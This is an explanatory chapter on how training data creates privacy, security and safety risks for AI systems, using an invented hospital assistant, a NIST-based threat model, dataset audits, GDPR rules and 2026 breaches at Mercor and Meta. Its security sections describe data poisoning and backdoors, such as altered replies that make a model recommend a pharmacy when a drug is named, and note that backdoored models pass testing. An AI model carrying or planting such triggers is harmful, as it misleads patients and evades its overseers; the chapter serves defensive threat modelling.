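# Privacy, security and safety threats in building AI systems from data

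## How data shapes an AI system, and who can read or change it

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer build on such models. Developers write a training procedure, which derives the model's knowledge and manners from training data (the corpus): text, images or records, most of which strangers created for other purposes. The corpus is too large for anyone to read in full. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, puts the text alone at more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading five tokens a second, day and night, would need over 60,000 years to finish.

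Anyone who can add to a model's data can influence the model, and querying the model may reveal some of that data. Data can also damage a model when nobody intends harm. To judge such a system, one therefore has to know how it was built and who had access at each stage.

### From web pages to a finished model

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took most of their text from Common Crawl, which copies public web pages and gives the copies away. They collected 252.6 billion documents. Automatic rules about spam, length, stray symbols and language removed 84.6% of them, and deduplication, which removes exact and near copies, cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. Some of the cleaning software was itself trained on data. The program that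 scored pages for quality learned from examples of good text that included real people's conversations with a chatbot.

Developers who combine ready-made datasets can collect the same page several times. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) used three well-known datasets that all derive from Common Crawl, and deduplication within and across its sources removed 11.6% of the tokens. A page in Common Crawl, whether it contains a private address or an attacker's text, can therefore reach a model through more than one dataset.

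Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, predicting each token from the ones before it, and then on a further 100 billion tokens that leaned toward mathematics, code and question answering. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into a better one. Olmo 3's post-training began with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) on example answers. Next came preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. These datasets are much smaller than the web crawl, but each example has more influence on the model. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining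 partly because it has an outsized effect on test results.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways developers release models into three groups: closed models, which people can use only through the company's own service; open-weight models, which people can download and run without learning what data went in, so they have to take the publisher's word for it; and open-source models such as Olmo 3, which come with their data and training recipe. Even with the data and recipe, outsiders usually can't confirm how a model was trained by repeating the training. Computers round numbers as they add, and different chips add in different orders, so an honest repetition ends with slightly different numbers. An outsider who finds a mismatch can't tell whether it came from rounding or undisclosed data. Donaghy and colleagues solved this problem for one small model by fixing the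 order of every operation, so that anyone can replay a training step and check that the result matches bit for bit.

Developers can keep collecting training data after they release an AI system. Anthropic may train on users' chats and coding sessions when they allow it or send feedback, and its *model training notice* also lists conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) shows this as a loop from the application back to the data, and points out that hostile feedback can reach the next version this way.

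### What training does to a model's parameters

A model consists of parameters, usually billions of numbers, which together determine the probability it gives to each possible next token. Training adjusts them. For each token in the corpus, the procedure computes a loss:

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token | tokens before it)

The loss is 3 bits if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/8, and 1 bit if it gave a probability of 1/2. The procedure then computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

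Training treats every record this way. Thousands of pages say in different words that Paris is the capital of France, and the small adjustments they cause add up, so the model can use the fact in sentences that weren't in its training data. This is called generalization. A phone number that appears on only one page follows no pattern, so the model can lower its loss on the number only by storing the digits. Storing particular training examples, beyond the general patterns in them, is called memorization. Ordinary training has no step that distinguishes between useful facts, secrets and lies, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on how far one record can move the parameters. Differential privacy, covered in a separate section, does set a limit.

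*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model stores. It compares the bits needed to write down a record using a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language, with the bits needed when the trained model is used as well. The paper calls the difference unintended memorization. For example, a reference model that has never seen a particular ten-digit phone number has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each digit, so writing down the number takes about 33 bits. If the trained model gives each correct digit a probability of 90%, it takes only 1.5 bits, so the model holds nearly 32 bits about that person. The comparison is useful because output alone is weak evidence of memorization, since a model may correctly answer a sum that was never in its training data.

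To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorized. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, models memorized until they reached that capacity, then stored less about individual samples as they learned reusable patterns. The measured figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter with a different family of models and another kind of random data, and reports its values as storage achieved, not as an upper bound.

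At either rate, a model can't store most of its pretraining data. A model with eight billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes at the higher rate, while a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. But this is an average, and models memorize more of the text that is repeated, which is one reason developers remove duplicates. After removing duplicates, the Olmo 3 team deliberately added back up to seven copies of the pages that scored highest for quality.

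### One dataset, three kinds of harm

A small dataset can fit easily within a model's capacity. The running example will be an invented hospital group that wants software to draft answers to patients' messages. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 messages from 10,000 patients, together with the replies that staff sent. If a message and its reply take up 600 bytes, the whole dataset is 30 megabytes. That is under 1% of what an eight-billion-parameter model could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 4% at 0.8. The hospital therefore cannot count on the data being too big for the model to store, although pretraining has already used much of that capacity and the model will not necessarily memorize the messages.

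A privacy harm happens when data gets out. Suppose one patient gave her phone number and diagnosis in several messages, and the finished assistant puts them into a draft for somebody else. In an extraction attack, someone deliberately gets a model to output training data it has memorized. In membership inference, the attacker only works out from the model's responses whether a given example was in the training data. Since this dataset contains only patients, even that can reveal that a person was treated there.

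One security threat is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, a contractor who prepares the files could alter a few hundred replies so that the model's drafts recommend a certain pharmacy whenever a message names a certain drug. The model would then have a backdoor, a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case the drug's name. Attackers prefer rare triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program, explains that a model with such a backdoor behaves as expected under normal conditions, even during testing.

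The safety harm can occur without an attacker or a leak. Suppose the nurses phone everyone whose message sounds urgent. The written replies then come mostly from mild cases, and most of them are reassuring. A model trained on those replies may tell a man with chest pain to rest and drink water, even though every record is genuine and every reply was right when a nurse wrote it.

These are worth keeping apart because they need different remedies. Access controls and checks for tampering would not help the man with chest pain; someone who knows how the clinic works has to notice which replies are missing. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split across generative AI as a whole, where people tend to address security threats with technical countermeasures, while addressing safety harms depends more on platform policy, legislation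 and cooperation between institutions. The categories can overlap, however, as when an attacker plants a backdoor to extract private data.

Attacks through training data are older than language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognizing computer worms. In 2008 researchers taught a spam filter to block legitimate mail by training it on spam padded with ordinary words. Real attackers were using similar methods by 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after Twitter users had taught it for less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to retrain its filter. BadNets, the first modern backdoor attack, came in 2017. It put a small patch on some training images, which taught a classifier to mislabel any picture with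 the patch. Each of these attacks aimed at one product or one narrow task. Language models are a broader target because their developers scrape pages that anyone can edit, and a single pretrained model then ends up inside many applications. The attacker does not need to control much of the web, since 250 documents were enough in one experiment.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Without one, "we tested for poisoning" has no definite meaning, because a test that detects poisoned text an outsider put on a web page may not detect changes made by an employee who can log in and edit the training data.

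For the vocabulary, most builders can use the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 and has not yet replaced. It sorts attacks on generative models by what the attacker is after:

- **Availability** (NISTAML.01): making the system useless or unreliable for others.
- **Integrity** (NISTAML.02): making it produce what the attacker wants.
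- **Privacy** (NISTAML.03): obtaining restricted information, including training data.
- **Misuse** (NISTAML.04): getting around the limits that the owner has placed on its use.

The taxonomy lists supply chain attacks, which come through third-party components, as a separate category (NISTAML.05). It also classifies attackers by what they can control. Training data control means inserting or changing training examples, query access means sending queries to the model, and model control means changing its parameters. Attackers also differ in how much they know, from black-box attackers, who see little more than the model's answers, to white-box attackers, who know everything about the model.

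Analysing the threats means going through the stages and asking who can read and who can write at each one. *SoK* (2026), a study of attackers who work together, distinguishes data owners, data providers, code providers, model providers, trainers, model owners, service providers and clients. One company may fill several of these roles, and an attacker may have an accomplice in another. The table applies NIST's categories to a typical language model.

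| Stage | Who can write, and why they might | Who can read, and why they might | Access needed | NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web authors, site editors, dataset vendors: to promote a product or plant a backdoor | Crawler staff, vendors, anyone who downloads a public dataset: to find personal records | To write, a page or file that the developer collects; to read, a copy of the dataset | Integrity, availability |
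| Cleaning and storage | Data engineers, contractors, suppliers of filtering code: sabotage or bribery | The same people, cloud administrators, intruders: to sell or leak records | An account on the storage system, or control of the code | Integrity, supply chain; plain theft of files is ordinary cybersecurity |
| Pretraining | Training staff, code suppliers: to plant hidden behavior | Training staff, intruders: to copy data or parameters | Control of the code, the data or the model | Integrity, supply chain |
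| Post-training | Annotators, dataset publishers, the base model's publisher: to plant a trigger or weaken refusals | Annotators and staff who handle real conversations: curiosity or profit | Training data control or model control | Integrity, misuse, supply chain |
| Release | Anyone who republishes an altered copy of open weights: to spread a backdoor | Users: to extract records or test for membership | Query access; model control if the weights are open | Privacy, misuse, supply chain |
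| Reuse of conversations | Users and automated accounts: to steer the next version | Reviewers, and users of the next version: to see other people's chats | An ordinary account whose chats or feedback enter training | Integrity, availability, privacy |

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out design flaws and other failures that occur without an adversary. A threat model that uses only its headings will have no place for the soothing replies, so the hospital needs to add a row for them.

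| Who | Can write | Can read | What could go wrong | NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient, or someone with a patient's password | Messages, but not the replies to them | That patient's messages; drafts that staff send | Flooding the dataset to steer advice; learning about another patient | Integrity, privacy |
| Nurses and doctors | Replies | Their own patients' messages, and every draft | Habits, gaps and old advice pass into the model | None: no attacker |
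| The contractor who prepares the files | Everything | Everything | Altered replies; a stolen or mislaid copy | Integrity; theft is ordinary cybersecurity |
| The base model's publisher | The parameters the hospital starts from | Nothing, if the hospital runs the model itself | A backdoor that survives fine-tuning | Supply chain |
| An outsider who gets to question the assistant | Nothing, unless the hospital trains on new chats | The assistant's answers | Extraction; finding out who was a patient | Privacy |

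Each row should be a sentence precise enough to test. The first could read, "A person with one patient account, who can send any number of messages but cannot write replies or see the training code, wants the assistant to recommend a particular clinic." This wording makes the weakness easy to find. The average patient contributed five messages, but nothing in the hospital's plan so far prevents one account from sending 500, which would make up 1% of the dataset.

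## Deciding which personal data to collect

Before the hospital decides how to protect its 50,000 messages, it has to decide whether it needs all of them and what entitles it to use them. Messages left out of the training files can't leak from them, and no contractor can alter them there. Developers of large models face the same choice with billions of records, most of them about people they have never dealt with. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a photograph of a face counts even without a name, as does a message whose details could reveal who wrote it.

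### Four sources and what people expected

| Source | Personal data it tends to contain | What the people in it expected |
|---|---|---|
| Web scrapes | Names, faces, résumés, contact details and some identity documents, often posted by somebody else | That visitors to one site would see it |
| Users' conversations | Health, work and family matters, including those of people who never used the product | An answer; some users also agreed to training |
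| Purchased company records | Staff chats, emails, files, customers' details | That colleagues would read them in order to do the work |
| Licensed or consented data | Whatever the contract or consent form covers | People who signed a form expected the use it described; people in licensed material may know nothing of the deal |

The right-hand column matters because the same fact can be harmless in one place and damaging in another. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. One of the paper's examples is a high school student who gave a news site an interview and a photograph for an article about a queer event. The photograph, captioned with the student's name, ended up in a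 dataset for training image models, which the student probably never thought about when agreeing to the article.

A developer who pays to license a photograph still hasn't asked for the consent of the person in it, because that person, the photographer who owns the copyright and the company that put the picture online may be three different parties. Consent is easier to get for chatbot conversations, since the developer can ask the user directly. But a woman who tells a chatbot about her father's dementia can only consent for herself, not for him.

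### What audits found in web data

Auditors of web-scale datasets draw a random sample, search it with software and check the results by hand. Hong and colleagues did this with DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl's 2014 to 2022 copies of the web. Users have downloaded it more than 2.2 million times. The researchers sampled 12.8 million entries, or one in a thousand. Software extracted any text in the images, and a detection tool flagged possible personal information in that text and in the captions. The researchers then inspected the flagged items in the categories they were studying.

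For résumés, a keyword search returned 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Removing templates, illegible scans and obviously invented people left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and counted a résumé only if a public profile or news item matched it on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year, which left 168. Since the sample is a thousandth of the whole, the full dataset should hold about 168,000 such images, with a 95% confidence interval in the paper of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number of résumés is probably much higher, because the strict matching rule excluded hundreds that looked genuine. Some of the 168 gave a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Others included details of other people, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth.

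The audit also tested CommonPool's face blurring, which the download script applies by default using boxes that a face detector drew in advance. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 with faces where the original detector had found none. They checked these by eye and confirmed that 854 showed real people. Scaled to the whole dataset, this gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces, which is again a minimum because both detectors miss some faces. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognize from the picture alone, though some were large and sharp.

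Other finds include passports, driver's licenses, credit cards with their security codes, and a picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. These finds prove that such data is present, but they are not a good estimate of how common it is.

Web data can also contain passwords and API keys, which are strings that let a program use an online service, often at the key owner's expense. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the company Truffle Security scanned 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. The scan found 11,908 secrets that worked when tested on the services they belonged to. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Web designers had reused many of them, 63% appeared on more than one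 page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

The title overstates the scan's findings. Truffle Security searched the raw archive, not the corpus of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and many of the keys were in web pages' code, which developers often remove when they extract the readable text. Still, the scan shows what a developer's filters have to catch, and the kind of repetition it found makes memorization more likely. Truffle Security couldn't explain the problem to 12,000 website owners, so it worked with the services that had issued the most keys to cancel or replace several thousand of them. This remedy doesn't work for personal data such as a diagnosis or a date of birth, which nobody can reissue.

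### The market in failed companies' messages

Developers who want AI agents to do office work need examples of office work, and the public web has few. Some now buy the internal records of companies that have closed. Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* (2026) reports that Shanna Johnson, chief executive of the transcription and captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of its Slack chats, emails and tickets from the task-tracking program Jira for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The money helped her pay the company's bills. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, guided her through the process.

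Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that SimpleClosure has handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders. If the total is close to $1 million, the average deal brought in little more than $10,000, and cielo24's price was exceptional. Many of the buyers build simulated workplaces where AI agents practice. They want the clutter of real records, such as half-finished threads, changes of plan and forgotten requests.

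Johnson could agree to the sale for the company, but the archive also held its employees' words, and a work archive usually holds those of customers and suppliers too. "It's identifiable people," Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes. SimpleClosure says it removes all personally identifiable information before a sale. It was keeping parts of its new marketplace in a test phase until that process was "rock solid", according to beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*, which reprints a longer part of the Forbes article. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data seller Protege, warned that if anonymization fails, buyers could see what particular people did, and a model could later reproduce that information. Samuels sells vetted data, so he benefits when buyers worry about unvetted data, but the next example supports his warning.

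### Redaction and what it leaves behind

Redaction software usually combines two methods. Pattern matching looks for strings with a fixed form, such as card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Named entity recognition uses a trained model to label words as names, places or dates, based on the surrounding sentence. The software then deletes each item it finds or replaces it with a label or an invented substitute.

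Both methods mistake other data for personal data and miss some personal data. In the CommonPool audit, the detection tool, Microsoft's Presidio, flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers and bank accounts, so Hong and colleagues checked its results by hand. It can also miss personal data that fits none of its patterns. Even a small error rate can leave many names behind. If 20,000 of the hospital's messages contain a name and the software finds 97% of the names, about 600 messages still have one. Removing only some personal information may also lead a model to memorize more of what remains, as happened in work that Hong and colleagues cite.

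Suppose the software makes no mistakes at all. On 10 March a patient writes:

> This is Marta Keller, 555-0142. I've been dizzy since Dr. Osei raised my lithium dose on 3 March. I'm site manager on the Millbrook bridge repair and we reopen in two weeks, so I have to be on my feet. Can I go back to the old dose?

The software finds both names, the phone number and the date:

> This is NAME, PHONE. I've been dizzy since Dr. NAME raised my lithium dose on DATE. I'm site manager on the Millbrook bridge repair and we reopen in two weeks, so I have to be on my feet. Can I go back to the old dose?

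Anyone in Millbrook can still tell who wrote this. The bridge has one site manager, and the local newspaper has probably printed her name. The reopening date is public, so a reader can count back two weeks and work out roughly when she wrote, even though the software removed the only date from the message. The reader also learns that she takes lithium, a drug doctors mostly prescribe for bipolar disorder.

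Her role, the project and the timing each reduce the number of patients she could be. If one in a hundred of the hospital's 10,000 patients works in construction, that leaves 100 people. If one in twenty of those runs a site, five remain, and the bridge narrows those to one. None of these details looks like an identifier, and a list of forbidden words would not include them. US health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier to remove, ending with a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Software has no pattern to search for when a characteristic is unique only because of who lives in the town.

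Deleting more words isn't always the answer, because the model needs some of them. A good reply depends on the drug, the symptom and the week that has passed since the dose changed. It doesn't depend on the bridge. An editor who knows the purpose can keep the first group and drop the second:

> I've been dizzy since my lithium dose went up a week ago. My job keeps me on my feet. Can I go back to the old dose?

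The staff reply needs the same editing, since it may also contain personal details, as when a nurse writes "Good luck with the bridge, Marta!" At two minutes a message, editing all 50,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A language model running on the hospital's own computers could do the editing, but someone would have to check its output.

The hospital can check for identifiable messages by asking staff who know the area to identify the patients in a random sample of finished messages. If they fail on all 500 messages in a sample, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of messages such staff could identify is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. (In general, zero successes in *n* tries puts the upper limit near 3/*n*.) That would still allow for up to 300 identifiable messages in the full set, and a determined stranger with a search engine may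 be able to identify more patients than the staff can.

Linked messages are riskier than single ones. The average patient wrote five, and if they all carry the same code, a reader can combine the job mentioned in one with the village mentioned in another. The hospital still needs the codes to limit how many messages one account contributes, and to find a patient's messages if she later withdraws. It can leave the codes out of the training files and store the table that connects messages to patients separately, with its own access controls.

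CommonPool's curators published the coordinates of every face they had found so that the script could blur the faces. Anyone who turns off the blurring can use the same coordinates to extract the faces from the images.

### Legal grounds in late 2026

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one. For scraped data it is hardly practical, since the developer has no way of reaching most of the people, and so developers usually rely on another, legitimate interest. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the large US technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board for its view of personal data in AI training. The board brings together the EU's national authorities, and the EDPB (2024) replied in Opinion 28/2024 that no legal basis ranks above another and that it is up to the developer to identify the right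 one. Legitimate interest then has to pass three steps:

1. **Interest.** The developer names a lawful and specific aim. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* lists two of the board's examples, a conversational agent that assists users and the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.
2. **Necessity.** The developer shows that the processing serves this aim and that less intrusive means, such as less personal data, would not do.
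3. **Balance.** The interest must not be outweighed by the rights and interests of the people concerned. What they could reasonably expect counts here, and so do measures that reduce the harm.

Legal commentaries on the EDPB's opinion emphasize different parts of it. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, emphasizes that legitimate interest can generally serve as a legal basis for developing and deploying models. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, from the law firm CMS, emphasizes that it can't be the default. Both are accurate, because the opinion allows developers to rely on legitimate interest but requires them to justify it case by case.

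This route is of little use to the hospital because health data belongs to the GDPR's special categories, which nobody may process without meeting a further condition, such as getting the patient's explicit consent. People who publish their own health details lose some of this protection, but sending a private message to a nurse doesn't count as publishing.

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate before the amendments can become law. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und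 Co* that the Parliament's political groups were far apart in October.

The Council's text would add an Article 88bis stating that developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. noyb, the privacy organization led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the article would make almost any use lawful "in the context of AI", including the use of old chats and social media posts, and that the safeguards the article mentions already apply. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German guide for people who work with AI, reads the article more narrowly because it refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. The cross-reference favors KIberblick's reading. But noyb's worry doesn't depend on the test disappearing, because naming AI training as a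 legitimate interest in the statute would strengthen a developer's position in any dispute.

The Council's text would also let special-category data remain in a training set only as an incidental residue. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. This would help a company whose web scrape picks up a stray medical letter, but not the hospital, which is collecting health data on purpose. Under the same text, data with the names replaced by codes would not be personal data in the hands of a third party who can't identify anyone from it. The hospital's contractor would gain nothing from this because, as KIberblick notes, anyone processing data on another's behalf stays under the GDPR. A company that bought Marta's message might also gain nothing, as long as it can look up who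 manages the bridge repair.

Unlike the GDPR, privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption covers less scraped web data than developers may hope. California's exemption applies only if the person, a government record or a widely distributed medium lawfully made the information public, so a leaked database posted on a forum wouldn't qualify. A developer would have to check how each item reached the web, which nobody does for 12.8 billion items.

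#### Opting out

People are unlikely to use a right to object if they don't know that a developer has their data. Under the GDPR, people can also object on demand only to direct marketing, and the right otherwise applies only in specific cases. On the web, site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid, but compliance is voluntary, and the person in a photograph often doesn't own the site it appears on. Common Crawl follows robots.txt. At the time of the audit, CommonPool's download tool ignored it and obeyed only tags attached to individual images, so an owner who had used robots.txt to exclude a whole site would also have had to tag every image.

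Most of the material in CommonPool went online before 2022, at a time when few people had reason to think about AI training. By April 2025, about a fifth of the sample's image links no longer worked, and in 19% of those cases the server denied access. The published table still contained the captions for those images, including any names in them. Hong and colleagues also traced one document showing a Social Security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but deleting that post would not have removed the copy they found on a second site.

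#### Describing the data

Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about the data they collected. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is one example. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a description of their datasets, including whether they contain personal information. Regulators and customers can use such summaries to see which kinds of source a developer used, but a person such as Marta Keller can't use them to find out whether the data includes her.

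### The argument over broad collection

Developers have serious reasons to collect data widely. Models generalize better from varied data, and new text is scarce. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said that AI labs had used up the public internet by late 2024, according to Forbes. Checking billions of records by hand is impossible, so a rule requiring it would amount to a ban. Governments also see an economic interest. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne, speaking for the Council presidency, said the proposed changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Wide collection may also make a model safer. If the hospital trained only on the tidiest and least sensitive messages, it would lose the frightened, rambling ones that an assistant may most need to handle well.

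Scraping public web pages can remove a protection that legal scholars call practical obscurity. A résumé on a forgotten page is technically open to everyone, but hardly anyone finds it until a scraper gathers it with billions of other pages in a form that anyone can search. This is critics' best answer to the many developers who also argue that the data was public anyway. Hong and colleagues also point to two older principles in the GDPR: collect only what a stated purpose requires, and don't reuse it for an incompatible one. Collecting billions of items in case they prove useful fits badly with both. Because so many models are trained on one dataset, Hong and colleagues would rather fix the dataset than each model.

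European regulators have resisted another part of the reform, the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change would remove protection from data in which codes replace names. The Council kept the old definition. noyb also disputes the economic argument, arguing that the companies with decades of stored user data are mostly American and that few European firms have the data or capital to compete.

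Much of this decision depends on how much worse a model gets without the personal details, which developers can measure. CommonPool's curators trained models with and without blurred faces and found similar performance on their tests, so the faces contributed little to those models. This won't be true of all personal data. A model that has never seen a politician's name can't answer questions about her, and a simulated office has to keep track of who asked whom for what, although invented names would work for that. A developer who runs the comparison, instead of simply collecting everything, has evidence for the necessity step of the legal test rather than only an assumption.

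The hospital can easily run this comparison. It can fine-tune one model on a few thousand edited messages and another on the originals, under the same legal permission and security controls, and have nurses grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. If the grades match, the hospital has no reason to keep the details that were edited out.

Asking for consent can make the data less representative. If 4,000 of the 10,000 patients agree, and they wrote as often as the rest, the hospital has 20,000 messages, which may well be enough. But people with stigmatized or frightening conditions may refuse more often, and the model would then see fewer messages like theirs. The hospital can compare the patients who agreed with those who refused, without reading the refused messages, by using counts it already keeps to run the clinic, such as age bands and the share of urgent calls. If a group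 is missing, the hospital can ask clinicians to invent example messages, or have the assistant pass those patients' questions straight to a nurse.

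## Guarding stored data and the people who handle it

The hospital's messages start out only in the clinic's messaging system, where staff read them to treat patients. Building the assistant creates more copies. The contractor gets an export and makes working files from it, the edited training set goes to a rented cloud server, and backup software copies all of these overnight. Nurses who grade test drafts see patients' messages on their screens. The fine-tuned model may be another copy, because its parameters can hold parts of the text.

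Large developers do the same with far more data and more people. They send material to labeling firms, which recruit people to write example answers or grade a model's answers. Their own engineers load data into internal tools for searching and analysis. Anyone who handles the data can read a record by opening a file, without attacking the model. In 2026, hackers stole data from a major supplier, Meta left recordings of its employees' work open to the whole company, and a journalist revealed that contractors were reading people's ChatGPT conversations as part of their job.

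### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. Meta was also a customer until the breach.

The hackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a security scanner called Trivy. A group known as TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by compromising the scanner, then published two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. They were online for only about 40 minutes, but stolen keys keep working after the malicious software is gone. According to Mercor's *Notice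 of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March.

Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data, including personal information about the "experts" it recruits. The larger figures for the amount taken come from the hackers and from people suing the company. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes. *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld's summary of one complaint, lists the allegedly stolen data as 211 gigabytes of candidate records with Social Security numbers, about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. The complaint takes these figures from public reporting, so they don't independently confirm the gang's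 claim.

A class action filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. Mercor says that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it has no evidence of fraud, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Both statements could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million.

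The AI companies also worried that Mercor's files may have included their rules for selecting and labeling data, from which a competitor could learn how they train their models. Mercor says the effect on customers was limited because its experts work on many customers' own platforms. Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it. OpenAI kept working with Mercor while it checked whether its proprietary datasets had leaked, and told reporters that the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that Anthropic declined to comment.

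Mercor offered the people affected two years of credit monitoring and said it had strengthened its security controls. It disputes other lawsuits alleging that it monitored contractors' computers and used recorded job interviews to train AI without adequate disclosure. Investors still seem interested. Dina reported that by July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October valuation.

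### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its US employees used their work laptops, including keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and some of what appeared on their screens. The company wanted to teach AI agents to operate software as people do, and it assured staff that the data was "not used for any other purpose", according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta called the program the Model Capability Initiative and required most employees to take part.

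Employees objected early that the software could pick up passwords, immigration documents and card details, and more than 1,600 of them signed a petition warning of possible breaches. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. These options could protect only part of what an employee wrote, because recordings of colleagues' screens would still include messages the employee had sent them.

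On Thursday 18 June Meta discovered that staff throughout the company could open the data. Engineers applied a fix within four hours, but it failed, and on Monday one of them warned that the databases were still open, according to Outlook Business (2026). According to the internal notice, there were 45,000 database tables, which included "private conversations, people and performance data", as quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta suspended the program that Monday.

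No outsider had broken in. Meta said it had designed the program with privacy safeguards and had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. The reliability of that assurance depends on Meta's records of who opened the tables. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, admitted to staff that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Outlook Business also cites a Reuters report from May, a month before the exposure, that the program was collecting more data than Meta had disclosed and storing it unencrypted.

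The program was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them.

### People who read ChatGPT conversations

Hundreds of contractors had authorized access to users' conversations and read them to help OpenAI improve ChatGPT, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents and real prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticizes several possible answers.

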